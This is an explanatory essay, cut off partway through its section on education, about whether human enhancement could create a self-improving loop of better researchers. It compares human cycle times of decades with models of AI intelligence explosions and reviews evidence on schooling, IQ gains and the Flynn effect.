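# Human self-enhancement and the speed of biological improvement loops

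## What it would mean for humans to improve their own researchers

Human enhancement is the attempt to raise a healthy person's abilities above the level they would otherwise reach, through means such as schooling, drugs, electrical stimulation of the brain, the choice or alteration of genes, and devices connected to the nervous system. People usually ask whether such methods work and whether they are safe and fair. They less often ask whether enhancement could lead to better methods of enhancement, since some of the people it makes more capable will become scientists who work on it. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) call the same possibility in machines recursive self-improvement, and the human version has come up mostly as a side topic in their discussions.

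In December 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *Recursive Self-Improvement*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, that an AI able to rewrite the algorithms it thinks with would have no real precedent in human history. A reader posting as Ian C. asked whether a human who modified the genes that shape his own brain would belong to the same class of recursion, only "with a longer cycle-time". Yudkowsky replied that returns would come slowly, even before counting the 18 years a child takes to grow up, because people understand so little of how genes affect brains and the brain is such a messy starting point. But he wrote that a generation born with an average IQ of 140 might change society to a degree that was "well-nigh inconceivable", though this would still not be the kind of feedback loop he had in mind.

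Another reader, whom Yudkowsky addressed as Ben, thought the 18 years hardly mattered. If each generation gained, say, 5 percent in insight on the one before, the gains would compound and a handful of generations might be enough. Yudkowsky agreed that this would probably be humanity's path "if not for those pesky computers" and the other technologies he expected long before ten more human generations had passed. Ten rounds of 5 percent compound to about 63 percent, and would take at least 180 years if each round waits for children to grow up. It is less clear what the 63 percent would measure, since "insight" has no unit.

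### The loop and its links

The machine version of the idea is much older than the blog post. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) argued that a machine that far surpassed every human at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could design even better ones. Those machines could do the same, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

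The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, spelled out a step that Good had left implicit: people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, and it designs better than people do, so it can design something better than itself. This argument doesn't carry over to human beings, because nobody designed the present generation of researchers. They came from ordinary reproduction and upbringing, and a woman cleverer than her parents has no special power to produce a child cleverer than herself. Chalmers calls a method of creating intelligence extendible if someone can improve the method and get a more intelligent result. Reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but if people have better sex, he remarks, "it does not follow that our babies will be geniuses". A human loop therefore needs an extendible method other than ordinary reproduction.

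An improvement loop is a process in which better researchers find ways to produce still better researchers. In humans, a cycle begins when a researcher devises a method of enhancement and someone applies it, making a person more capable than they would otherwise have been. That person goes into research, either on enhancement itself or on a field it depends on, such as genetics or neuroscience. Their research leads to a better method, which is then used on someone else. The time this takes is the cycle time, and the amount by which the researchers have improved at the end is the gain per cycle.

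*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) illustrates why the gain per cycle and the delay between cycles need separate names. In the first nuclear pile, at Chicago in 1942, each neutron led on average to 1.0006 further neutrons, and activity doubled every two minutes. The doubling took that long because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons came out late. If the neutrons released immediately had produced the same multiplication on their own, activity would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky says he intends no argument by analogy, but the distinction between gain and delay applies well enough to a research community.

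A round of the human loop can fail at any step. The method may do nothing for people who are already able and well taught, which describes most researchers. The enhanced person may prefer law or music to research. Chalmers allows for a similar failure in machines, counting disinclination, along with disasters and active prevention, among the "defeaters" that could keep intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. In Good's picture, though, inventing the method and producing the better designer happen in a single act of design. With people, these are separate events, often decades apart, and the enhanced person can choose whether to continue the loop.

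People most easily take for granted the link from better researchers back to better methods. In a later paper that Yudkowsky quotes, Chalmers calls the corresponding assumption for machines the "proportionality thesis": a given increase in a system's intelligence brings an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. Nothing guarantees this for human researchers. If each improvement in enhancement is harder to find than the last, a cleverer generation may have to work hard just to match its parents' progress. In that case the loop dies out even though every person in the chain has gained something.

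The main routes to enhancement differ in which of these links they still lack. Education already reaches every researcher, so no one has to invent a first method or wait for permission to use it. It would still have to supply the return link, in which better-taught researchers discover better ways of teaching and the next cohort ends up ahead of them, instead of spending longer in school to reach the same place. Drugs and brain stimulation could act on a working scientist within an hour, but the enhancement link is doubtful, since they may not produce lasting gains in healthy, highly trained people. In *The Biointelligence Explosion*, even David Pearce, a philosopher with very high hopes for biological enhancement, concedes that the drugs he discusses are short-acting and that their benefits, if any, do not accumulate.

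Selecting embryos or editing their genes would change a person for life, but an enhanced embryo would take decades to become a working scientist. Pearce expects the cumulative gains from this route to take hundreds and perhaps thousands of years, and he hopes for faster gains from adults who edit their own genes. He also observes that randomised trials of radical genetic enhancement would take decades because humans live so long. That would also slow the return link from researchers to better methods, because researchers must find out whether a method worked before they can improve on it. For brain-computer interfaces, which read signals from the brain or write signals to it, the open question is whether they make users better thinkers or only let them operate a machine faster.

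### Better tools and a better thinker

That last difference comes up throughout the subject. Suppose a geneticist writes a program that compares genomes a hundred times faster than any before it. Every colleague who installs it does better work, and it stays useful after she retires, but with the computer off they remember and reason exactly as they did before. Now suppose her work leads instead to children who, as adults, can hold more of a problem in mind at once and see sooner where an argument fails. They will get more out of her program, write a better successor to it, and do better work in fields where the program is no use.

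In his 2008 post, Yudkowsky divides the same subject into layers. The bottom layer is the brain's circuitry, which natural selection built. Above it are discoveries about how to discover, such as science and mathematics, then ordinary knowledge, such as how gravity works, and then practical work, such as building a bridge. By his account, farming and science transformed the upper layers but left the circuitry roughly constant for the last ten thousand years. Recursion, in his sense, begins when practical work changes the bottom layer. His example is an AI asked to write a better algorithm than X for storing and retrieving memories. If the AI uses X for its own memories, it can adopt the new algorithm and so change how it thinks. Ian C.'s question was a good one because a person who edits the genes behind a brain is also working on the bottom layer, however clumsily.

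The line between tool and thinker is not perfectly sharp. Algebra is a tool, but learning it physically alters the brain. Another reader of the post raised a similar objection, pointing out that brains grow new cells and reassign whole areas with practice. Yudkowsky replied that by constant brains he meant constant machinery for learning, not constant connections between neurons. Under that workable distinction, algebra is a tool, while a gene that speeds up learning algebra changes the thinker. The economist Robin Hanson, who shared the blog with Yudkowsky at the time, commented that almost any development can be described as something entirely new or as another case of something familiar, and that the issue is which description makes the most sense to use.

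The difference between better tools and better thinkers matters for the improvement loop because a tool's benefit to the next round depends on what the tool does. A faster genome program helps the search for genetic enhancements, while a faster way of designing bridges does very little for it. A better thinker would be better at the search whatever form it took. So tools can be part of a loop, but the claim that tools alone could form one is weaker than the one in Ian C.'s question.

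### IQ points and research ability

Any estimate of the gain per cycle needs a unit, and most of the literature on enhancement uses the IQ point. An IQ test is a set of reasoning, memory and vocabulary problems. Test makers give it to a large sample of the population and convert the raw results to a scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation, which measures spread, of 15. They fit the scores to a bell-shaped curve, so about two thirds of people score within one standard deviation of the average, between 85 and 115, and about one person in 44 scores above 130.

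In Yudkowsky's hypothetical generation with an average IQ of 140, half of people would score above 140, compared with about one in 260 today. If the spread stayed the same, about one in eleven would score above 160, compared with roughly one in 30,000 now. These figures are only arithmetic on the bell curve, and real tests are unreliable so far from the average because too few people score there to calibrate them well. Still, the figures explain why he called the effect huge while denying that it would be an explosion. Most of the effect on research would come from people with extreme scores, and there would be thousands of times as many of them.

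An IQ score measures a person's standing relative to other people, not an amount of intelligence. The scale has no true zero, so someone who scores 140 is not 40 percent more intelligent than someone who scores 100, and Ben's 5 percent gain in insight cannot be converted into points. Predicting how many more discoveries a group of scientists will make after a ten-point gain requires a separate estimate of how research output varies with test scores, which is often the weakest number in such a calculation.

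IQ scores are also an imperfect guide to research ability. Test takers work alone on short problems with known answers, while researchers choose problems whose answers nobody knows, may spend years on one, and usually work with others. Research results depend on knowledge, persistence, judgement about what is worth doing, good colleagues and money, and an IQ test measures few of these. Scores do predict success at school and in many kinds of work, but only loosely, and two scientists with the same score can have very different careers. People can also raise their scores without raising the underlying ability, most obviously by practising the test.

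Chalmers faces a more general form of this problem. His version of Good's argument assumes that intelligence is a real property and that one system can have more of it than another, and he grants that someone might dispute both assumptions. The human loop needs only that some people are better than others at finding methods of enhancement, and that a method can produce more of those people. A rise in IQ is some evidence that a method does this, and often the only evidence anyone has collected.

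### Three possible answers

People have given three answers to the question of whether humanity has an improvement loop. The first is that it has none, because humans have improved their tools and knowledge enormously but have never improved the thinker. The entry *recursive self improvement* on the web forum LessWrong describes the handing down of knowledge and infrastructure as a type of self-improvement, "but it is not recursive". The second is that a human loop is possible, or has perhaps begun, but is slow because each round takes decades. Ian C.'s question and Pearce's timetable for genetic change both suggest this view. The third is that the loop has been running for a very long time through culture, as schools, writing, instruments and scientific institutions produce people who are better at research than their predecessors and who go on to improve the schools and instruments. Yudkowsky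 wrote his post partly against people who held this third view, and several of them defended it in the comments.

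## How long one human cycle takes, and what that does to growth

The length of a human cycle, from using one method to discovering a better one, depends mostly on how old people are when they are enhanced. If the method acts on embryos, the enhanced people must grow up and train as scientists before they can help discover a better one.

### From embryo to working scientist

Creating embryos by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), testing them and carrying one to term takes about a year. School ends at around 18, a first degree takes three or four more years, and a doctorate often takes another five or six, which brings a scientist to her late twenties. But a doctorate only roughly marks when independent research begins, so the age at which scientists make their discoveries is a better measure.

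In *Age and Great Invention* (2008), the economist Benjamin Jones studied the ages at which more than 500 Nobel prizewinners and 286 notable inventors of the 20th century did the work that made their names. About 42 percent of the achievements came in the person's thirties, 30 percent in their forties and 14 percent after 50. Only 7 percent of the sample had made a great achievement by 26, the age at which Paul Dirac and Albert Einstein did major work, and nobody had before 19.

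These ages partly reflect how many people of each age were around to make discoveries, so Jones used American census records to estimate how likely an American of a given age was to make one. By his estimate, great innovators became active in research at about 23 in 1900 and at about 31 in 2000. Their most productive age rose from about 30 to nearly 40, and they gained nothing in later life to make up for the lost early years.

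On these figures, a child selected as an embryo would start an active research career about 32 years after selection. Five to ten more years seems a fair allowance for her to find a better method, since Jones's innovators peak in their late thirties. The whole cycle would then take roughly 37 to 42 years. But Jones studied exceptional people, and an enhanced child who became an ordinary scientist might take longer or never find a better method.

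Researchers also have to find out whether the enhancement worked. Some of this testing would add no time to the cycle, because the first enhanced children would take intelligence tests at school. By the time they became scientists, researchers would have about twenty years of results. But a test score at age ten is a weak guide to research ability, and the only direct check is what those children discover as adults. Waiting for that evidence before adopting the next method would add perhaps another ten years to the cycle, and more if researchers also wanted to rule out harms that appear in middle age.

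A method that acts on someone older avoids much of the delay. The table uses Jones's figure of 31 for the age at which active research starts and allows five to ten years for finding a better method. The times exclude any extra years for trials and approval.

| Who receives the enhancement | Years until active research | Cycle time in years |
|---|---|---|
| An embryo | about 32 | 37 to 42 |
| A child starting school at 6 | 25 | 30 to 35 |
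| A doctoral student aged 24 | 7 | 12 to 17 |
| A working researcher | 0 | 5 to 10 |

Education can therefore have a long cycle or a fairly short one, depending on which stage someone improves. A drug that made working scientists better thinkers would have the shortest cycle, if such a drug existed. For methods that act early in life, 30 years is a convenient round figure. It is optimistic for embryos, because it is based on a scientist who starts research at 23, as people did in 1900, and needs only six more years to find a better method.

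### Generation length is a separate clock

Generation length is the average age of parents at the birth of their children. In *Human generation times across the past 250,000 years*, Wang, Al-Saffar and colleagues (2023) estimated it at 26.9 years, with a standard error of 3.4 years. Fathers averaged 30.7 years and mothers 23.2. Parents pass on a slightly different mix of new mutations as they get older. The team measured this relationship in 1,247 Icelandic families with recorded parental ages, then applied it to 25.3 million genetic variants whose dates of origin it could estimate. By this estimate, generation length fell from about 29.8 years some 38,000 years ago to 24.9 years about 6,400 years ago, and has risen since.

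Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Limited role of generation time changes in driving the evolution*, argue that changes in generation length explain only a limited part of how the human mix of mutations has shifted. If they are right, that mix is a poor record of how old parents were, and the estimated rises and falls in generation length over the millennia may not be real. The overall average is better supported because estimates from present-day hunter-gatherers, which don't rely on mutations, are similar. Their generation length is about 32 years for men and 26 for women, according to the estimates in *X-Linked MTMR8 Diversity and Evolutionary History of Sub-Saharan Populations*.

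Generation length and the cycle time are both about 30 years, but they measure different things. A woman can have a child at 27 without having done any research, and a 40-year-old scientist can use a new method on a stranger's embryo as soon as she has developed it. Generation length matters when gains build up down a family line, because children selected as embryos must grow up before anyone can select among their own embryos. Laboratory methods that breed several genetic generations in a dish would remove that wait, but a child would still take decades to become a scientist.

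Families could also accumulate gains by repeating the same selection in every generation, but if nobody improved the method, this would be ordinary breeding rather than an improvement loop.

### The longer climb to the frontier

The human cycle got longer between 1900 and 2000, as the innovators Jones studied came to start innovating eight years later in life. He attributes this to each generation having more to learn before it can add anything new. Among Nobel prizewinners, the age at the highest degree, nearly always a doctorate, rose by about four years over the century.

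To test whether training was necessary or just a formality that had grown longer, Jones looked at prizewinners whose studies a world war had interrupted between their first degree and their doctorate. They finished their doctorates about two years later than others, so they had evidently made up the missing training after the war. People who were between 20 and 25 during either war were also less likely to make a great discovery between 25 and 30, after the fighting had ended.

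In Jones's model, a researcher chooses the length of her training to produce as much as possible over her lifetime. Another year of study raises what she can do in every later year, but she gives up a year of work at her present level. As the body of knowledge grows, the best time to stop studying comes later. If her teachers had to master three ideas before discovering a fourth, she has to master all four before she can attempt a fifth.

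Jones (2008), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’*, found a similar pattern among ordinary inventors in American patent records from 1975 to 1999. The average age at a first patent rose by 0.66 years per decade. The average itself, typically about 29, is less informative than the trend, because Jones counted only people whose first recorded patent came between the ages of 25 and 35. He did this to avoid mistaking experienced inventors for beginners, but the restriction alone keeps the average near 30. He found birth dates by matching names and postcodes on a public website, which worked for about a quarter of the inventors he looked up, and the inventors he matched were not a random sample.

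His other two trends don't depend on birth dates. The average number of inventors on a patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33 over the period, and the chance that an inventor working alone would change fields between patents fell by about 6 percent per decade. People who train for longer and still end up with narrower expertise must be facing a larger body of knowledge. Drug patents, the category closest to enhancement, had the largest teams, averaging 2.91 inventors, so even a very able newcomer to enhancement research would usually need colleagues with knowledge she lacks.

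The age trend has reversed at least once. In the early 20th century, future Nobel prizewinners in physics earned their doctorates and made their discoveries at increasingly young ages, which reached their lowest point in the late 1920s, when quantum mechanics was taking shape. Jones suggests that when the old theory failed, young physicists had less to learn before they reached the frontier. Enhancement might also shorten the cycle directly, because a cleverer student could learn the same material sooner. No one has measured how much time that would save, and faster learning would not shorten pregnancy or early childhood.

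Starting later also lowers the gain per cycle. Jones estimates that late starts cut innovators' lifetime potential by 30 percent over the century, other things equal. Spread evenly, that is about 10 percent every 30 years, so a loop that made each new generation of researchers 10 percent more productive over a lifetime would do little more than offset the loss.

Aggregate figures are worse still. Jones calculates that the typical research worker in the 2000s contributed about 30 percent as much to productivity growth as one in 1900, which amounts to a fall of about 30 percent every 30 years. If enhancement research followed the same course, each cycle would have to make researchers more than 40 percent better for each to contribute as much as a researcher in the previous generation. Over the 20th century, the world made up for much of this decline by employing far more researchers.

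### Replacing a workforce one cohort at a time

Enhanced people would enter research alongside many unenhanced colleagues. Suppose that careers last 40 years and that the same number of people start each year. The first enhanced year-group would then make up 2.5 percent of the workforce. If every later year-group had the same enhancement, enhanced researchers would make up half the workforce after 20 years and all of it after 40, which is about 72 years after the first embryos were selected. If each enhanced researcher had a gain of 10 percent, the workforce average would rise by a quarter of a percentage point a year during the changeover and not at all before it.

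Enhanced researchers' share of discoveries would grow faster than their share of all researchers, because researchers produce much less late in life. In Jones's sample, about 86 percent of the great achievements came by age 50. The oldest enhanced researchers would reach 50 about 19 years into their careers, and by then all younger researchers would be enhanced.

One enhanced team with a better method would be enough to start the next round of the loop before all the unenhanced researchers retire. But there would be few enhanced researchers at first. If progress depends on the work of the whole field, the gain that matters is closer to the average across the workforce than to the gain of its newest members.

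Because cohorts overlap, new rounds also start every year, so progress would look smooth, but each round takes just as long. A person born from an embryo selected this year won't do research for three decades, no matter how many embryos were selected the year before.

### A model of growth in steps

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (August 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord examined how such delays affect growth. He was writing about AI systems that build better AI systems, but his argument applies to any loop that proceeds in separate steps.

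Many earlier models treat improvement as continuous. Ability A rises at a rate that depends on its current level, often according to the equation dA/dt = kA^r, where k and r are constants. If r is 1, growth is exponential, as with compound interest. If r is more than 1, the percentage growth rate also rises, and A approaches infinity at a finite date. Ord calls any growth that does this singular, whatever equation produces it. Few people take the infinity literally, and Ord doubts that anyone in the field does. Something the equation leaves out must take over by that date.

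Real loops don't improve continuously, because a successor is no help until somebody has finished it. Ord therefore counts completed cycles. Let A(n) be the ability of the researchers after n cycles, and let f(A(n)) be the amount that one more cycle adds when ability stands at A(n). Then

A(n+1) = A(n) + f(A(n)).

If f(A) is always 5, ability rises by 5 units per cycle. If f(A) is a tenth of A, ability rises by 10 percent per cycle. If f(A) is A squared, ability rises by a larger percentage each cycle.

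This formula gives ability by cycle, not by year, so Ord writes T(n) for the length of the nth cycle. He calls this the generation time, by analogy with the spread of populations, diseases and nuclear chain reactions. The name is confusing when the loop consists of people, because Ord's example of a generation time is the average age of a parent at the birth of each child. The nth cycle ends at time T(1) + T(2) + ... + T(n). On any date, ability is what it was at the end of the last completed cycle, so a graph of ability against time is a staircase whose steps are T(n) deep and f(A(n)) high.

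By Ord's theorem, this stepwise growth is singular, meaning that ability becomes infinite in a finite time, if and only if two conditions hold. The sum of all the cycle times must stay below some finite total however many cycles one adds, and ability must grow without bound as the cycles go by.

Cycles of a half, a quarter, an eighth of a year and so on meet the condition on time, because infinitely many of them fit into one year. Cycles of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on do not, although they also shrink towards zero, because their sum grows without limit. The condition is necessary because a finite number of finite steps cannot carry ability past every finite level, so ability can do this by some date only if infinitely many steps fit in before it. If they do fit, and together they carry ability past every level, ability will have passed them all by that date.

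Far exceeding one condition does not make up for missing the other. Ord compares two loops. In the first, each cycle multiplies ability by 2 to the power of A, which is extremely fast growth, but cycle length shrinks only as 1/n, so there is no singularity. In the second, the nth cycle adds only 1/n to ability, but cycle length shrinks slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, so the loop reaches a singularity.

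If every cycle takes at least 20 years, at most fifty fit into a thousand years. Each adds a finite amount, so ability after a thousand years is finite, whatever the function f. As Ord points out, a loop with a minimum cycle time can never grow faster than one that takes the minimum every time.

People who grow from embryos face such a floor. If the first cycle took 30 years and each later one took 10 percent less time, infinitely many cycles would mathematically fit into 300 years. But the sixth cycle, starting after about 123 years, would have to last less than 18 years, when nobody in Jones's sample had made a great discovery before 19, and the thirty-seventh would have to be shorter than a pregnancy.

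The staircase ignores the overlap between cohorts, but allowing for it doesn't make singular growth possible. Ord notes that a continuous equation cannot produce a singularity either if the rate of improvement depends on ability a fixed time earlier. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) proves this for a related model of AI research, in which the useful labour at any date depends on ability some fixed time before, while the difficulty of finding new ideas depends on the present state of knowledge. Any fixed delay, however short, keeps ability finite at every date.

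The proof does not cover a system with an extra channel of instant feedback. In human research, tools come close to providing one, since a geneticist can share a better program with her colleagues while the enhanced children are still at school. Writing the program and putting it to use still takes time, so the cycle for tools is much shorter but not instant.

A long delay also makes a self-sustaining loop hard to recognise. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models how feedback in AI research could come to sustain its own acceleration. In the model, the length of the delay determines how soon this can be recognised, and rapid growth is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of it. With a delay of 30 years, even a self-sustaining human loop might look unremarkable for several generations.

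### Two examples with a 30-year cycle

Suppose each cycle takes 30 years and makes the researchers 10 percent better, on some scale where such a percentage makes sense. Ord's formula for the doubling time is the cycle time divided by the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of ability after the cycle to ability before it. Here the ratio is 1.1, whose base-2 logarithm is about 0.1375, so the doubling time is 30 / 0.1375, or about 218 years. Ability grows exponentially, at about 0.32 percent a year.

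Modest changes to the inputs still leave the doubling time above a century. It is 145 years with a 20-year cycle and a 10 percent gain per cycle, and 114 years with a 30-year cycle and a 20 percent gain. Doubling researchers' ability within a 40-year career would require a gain of 68 percent per 30-year cycle. A method that worked on adult scientists and had a five-year cycle would double ability in about 36 years with a 10 percent gain per cycle.

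The other example tests the theorem and is far beyond any known method of enhancement. The gain per cycle is f(A) = A², and ability starts at A = 1. The researchers gain 1 over the first 30-year cycle and reach 2, then gain 4 and reach 6, then gain 36 and reach 42. The continuous version of the same rule is dA/dt = A²/30, with t in years. Its solution is A = 30 / (30 − t), which becomes infinite at year 30, when the denominator reaches zero.

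The table compares these two with a delayed version, dA/dt = A(t − 30)²/30, which better matches a workforce that takes in new people every year. In the delayed version, ability is set to 1 for the 30 years before the start.

| Year | Continuous | In 30-year steps | Continuous with a 30-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 15 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 27 | 10 | 1 | 1.9 |
| 30 | infinite | 2 | 2 |
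| 60 | – | 6 | 4.3 |
| 90 | – | 42 | 13.3 |

The continuous equation reaches infinity because every small gain immediately contributes to further gains. Applied to people, it would have children doing a full share of the research by year 15. If each gain instead takes 30 years to start contributing, the same rule gives a modest result at year 30 and larger ones later, but never an infinite one.

The example also shows why the doubling time can mislead. Ord points out that it combines the size of the gain with the length of the cycle, while only the length of the cycle determines whether growth can be singular. In the stepped loop, the doubling time falls from 30 years in the first cycle to 19 in the second and 11 in the third, and it keeps falling towards zero, which could be mistaken for a sign that the loop is heading for a singularity.

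### What the model leaves out

The most awkward omission is a scale for A, since percentages are meaningless for IQ points. Ord illustrates the problem with chess. Players' Elo ratings rise in proportion to the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, which gives the odds of beating a given opponent. Chess programs' progress has been roughly linear in Elo and exponential in those odds, and both descriptions are correct.

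Whether growth from enhancement counts as super-exponential can also depend on the scale used to measure it. If every cycle added ten IQ points, growth would be linear in points. If each extra ten points also multiplied research output by the same factor, the same children and discoveries would represent exponential growth in output. Ord notes that a quantity can grow super-exponentially while its logarithm does not.

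Whether growth is singular depends less on the scale. If two measures can only become infinite together, they agree on whether a singularity occurs, so the argument from a minimum cycle time holds for both. Measures can disagree when one can become infinite while the other stays finite. If enhancement brought a person's errors down to exactly zero, the average time between her errors would become infinite in a single step, while the share of questions she got right would reach 100 percent. Ord compares this to the singularity that physicists once found at the edge of a black hole, which turned out to come from their choice of coordinates.

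The model also treats f as depending only on ability. It leaves out money, the number of researchers and discoveries in other fields, all of which affect how fast enhancement improves. It omits the growing burden of knowledge, which would make the same ability yield less with each cycle. Ord discusses ceilings separately and expects real growth to level off somewhere, perhaps well short of any ultimate limit on intelligence.

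No one can tell from a limited stretch of growth whether the loop will end in a singularity, because that also depends on every later cycle. This hardly matters for a human loop, since the length of childhood already rules out a singularity. It would still be hard to tell whether growth is exponential or faster, with only three or four cycles in a century and rough measurements of each.

Growth can still be super-exponential with a fixed cycle time if the percentage gain keeps rising. If the gain were 10 percent in the first 30-year cycle, 20 percent in the second, 30 percent in the third and so on, ability after ten cycles, or 300 years, would be about 67 times its starting level, compared with 2.6 times for a steady 10 percent. Each generation of researchers would have to find a larger percentage gain than the last, against the trend Jones found in the 20th century.

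Shortening the cycle would also speed up growth, but only until the cycle could get no shorter. If a loop with a 10 percent gain per cycle went from 40 years to 20, its growth would rise from about 0.24 percent a year to about 0.48 percent and stay there. AI developers have much more room to shorten their cycles, since Ord counts feedback loops in AI research that range from decades down to seconds. Enhancement that starts with embryos can perhaps halve the cycle. Larger savings would have to come from methods that work on schoolchildren, students or adults.

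## Education

Schooling is the oldest way of producing better researchers. Pupils could gain more from it by staying longer or by learning more in the same time. Most of the evidence on how schooling affects intelligence concerns longer schooling. This is a poor basis for an improvement loop because each added year delays the start of a research career.

### What an extra year adds

People who spend more years in school score higher on intelligence tests, but clever children also tend to stay in school longer, so the correlation doesn't show how much schooling raises scores. *How much does education improve intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) pooled 142 estimates from 42 datasets covering 615,812 people. It included only studies that used one of three designs meant to separate the two explanations.

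| Design | Comparison | People | Average age at final test | IQ points per extra year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier test | People with the same earlier score but different amounts of education | 51,645 | 63 | 1.2 |
| Change in the law | People who went through school before and after compulsory schooling got longer | 456,963 | 48 | 2.1 |
| Birthday cutoff | Children of almost the same age in adjacent school years | 107,204 | 10 | 5.2 |

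Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine in the 1950s and 1960s, but some districts made the change years before others. Brinch and Galloway used this staggered timing and the tests young men took on entering military service to estimate that each extra year of schooling raised IQ scores by 3.7 points.

The largest of the three estimates is the least useful for estimating the gains for researchers. It comes from children of about ten, and Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found no study that had followed such children into adulthood. Many of the children's tests also covered reading, arithmetic and other things that schools teach directly, and on those tests the gain was 6.2 points a year, against 3.8 on the rest. The estimate from changes in the law describes people who would otherwise have left school as early as they could, few of whom were likely to become scientists.

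The earlier-test design covers university, so it comes closest to the training of researchers, but it probably overstates the gain. Suppose two people both score 115 at age ten and only one goes to university. Because any single score is partly luck, the one who went was probably already a little more able than the other at ten. A study that treats them as equally able at that age will attribute this difference to university.

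Eriksson, Sorjonen and colleagues (2024), in *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect*, corrected for unreliable measurement in data on British people born in 1970. They also allowed for the crudeness of the adult numeracy test, which had only 23 possible scores and on which many able people got full marks. They estimated a gain of 0.4 IQ points per year of higher education, with somewhat more of the benefit in the first two years. The figure is rough because they had to assume that numeracy and intelligence were the same thing.

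Nine years of university, ending in a doctorate, would add about 11 IQ points at 1.2 points a year, or fewer than 4 at 0.4. Today's researchers have already had this gain. A tenth year would add perhaps half a point for each researcher in the next generation and take a year out of a 40-year career.

### General ability or particular skills

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists attribute this to a factor called general ability, or *g*. If schooling raises *g*, it improves thinking in the sense that matters most for the loop, whereas raising only vocabulary or arithmetic is closer to giving people tools. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob could not determine which it does, because nearly all the studies they analyzed reported results for separate tests.

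Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015), in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, tested whether schooling improves general cognitive ability (*g*) or particular skills. They studied 1,091 people born in 1936, most of whom had taken an intelligence test in Scotland at age 11, and gave them ten different tests at about age 70. They compared three statistical models, in which schooling raised scores through *g* alone, through both *g* and particular skills, or through particular skills alone. The last model fitted best. Schooling had a direct link to seven of the ten tests, most strongly to one of memory for stories. The three tests with no direct link all required people to hold a sequence in mind, and two of them also required people to rearrange it. This result is discouraging because geneticists and mathematicians need to hold several things in mind at once.

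More recent work on children is more encouraging. Judd, Sauce and Klingberg (2022), in *Schooling substantially improves intelligence*, applied the birthday-cutoff method to 6,567 children aged 9 to 11, and found that schooling improved working memory and reasoning as well as knowledge. The gain from two years of school was larger than the gaps linked to family circumstances or to children's polygenic scores, which are predictions that add up the small effects of many genetic variants. But these children were still at school, whereas the Scottish volunteers had left more than half a century earlier, and gains in working memory may not last that long.

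A skill can also be specific without being trivial. *The cultural construction of "executive function"* argues that performance on standard laboratory tests draws partly on skills that develop with formal schooling. People who never went to school often struggle with a logical syllogism, for example, but do much better when told to imagine it is set in another world. School teaches the habit of reasoning from premises without asking whether they fit everyday life, and scientists use it constantly.

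### A century of rising scores

Average scores on intelligence tests rose through most of the 20th century. Researchers call this the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, who documented it in the 1980s. Pietschnig and Voracek (2015), in *One Century of Global IQ Gains*, analysed results from almost 4 million people in 31 countries between 1909 and 2013, and found an average gain of 0.28 IQ points a year, or about 8 points in 30 years.

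If a gain of 28 points is taken literally, about 45 percent of people today would score above 130 by the standards of a century ago, when about 2 percent did. The gain would also cover most of the distance to Yudkowsky's hypothetical average of 140. Society changed enormously in that century, but few people would claim that nearly half the population is now as able as the top 2 percent was then. By Jones's calculation, output per researcher fell over the same period despite the rise in scores.

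Part of the explanation is that scores rose faster on tests of abstract reasoning (0.41 points a year) than on tests of vocabulary and knowledge (0.21), although schools mostly teach knowledge. People may have become more used to abstract puzzles without becoming much better at other things. Giangrande, Womack and colleagues found in *To g or Not to g?* (2026) that gains among children aged 7 to 15 differed between subtests and were not strictly proportional to how well each subtest measures *g*.

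Researchers have proposed many causes for the rise in IQ test scores. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* (Andrzejewski, Oberleiter and colleagues, 2024) lists better nutrition around birth, medical care and schooling as the most often cited. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores* also lists family size, lead in the blood, exposure to technology and people's approach to taking tests. Education probably accounts for some of the rise, since longer schooling raises scores and people now spend longer in school, but no one has established how much.

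The rise in test scores has also stopped or reversed in several countries. The best-studied case is Norway, where average scores rose among male conscripts born between 1962 and 1975 and then fell among those born later. Medical Xpress (2018) reported a decline of about seven points per generation, based on 730,000 tests. One theory was that less able parents were having more children, which had lowered the population's genetic potential for decades while better living conditions hid the decline.

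Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2018), in *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused*, compared brothers to test whether IQ scores in Norway were falling because less able families were having more children. That would lower the population average, but it would not make younger brothers score worse than older ones beyond the usual small effect of birth order. The rise, the turning point and the decline all appeared within families. Bratsberg (2019), in *Norwegian IQ scores are falling*, added that men with higher scores had, if anything, more children. So something in the environment had changed, but the data didn't show what.

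The tests themselves may partly explain the reported declines in scores. According to *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries*, researchers have linked the Norwegian decline to people's reliance on digital tools for arithmetic and to outdated vocabulary questions. Andrzejewski and colleagues describe an apparent fall in France that disappeared when other researchers reanalysed the data, because some questions had not worked in the same way for both groups. In Austria, Andrzejewski and colleagues found that scores were still rising between 2005 and 2018.

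If each better-educated generation had raised an even better-educated one, scores in a rich country with universal schooling should have kept rising. The pattern in Norway looks more like a population catching up with good conditions and then levelling off, though that doesn't explain why scores fell.

### Gains that fade and practice that doesn't transfer

Ritchie and Tucker-Drob observe that the gains from starting education earlier, through targeted programmes such as preschool, tend to fade by early adulthood. In 2015 the psychologist John Protzko pooled randomised trials of such programmes and found that participants lost their advantage after the programme ended, and not because the other children improved faster.

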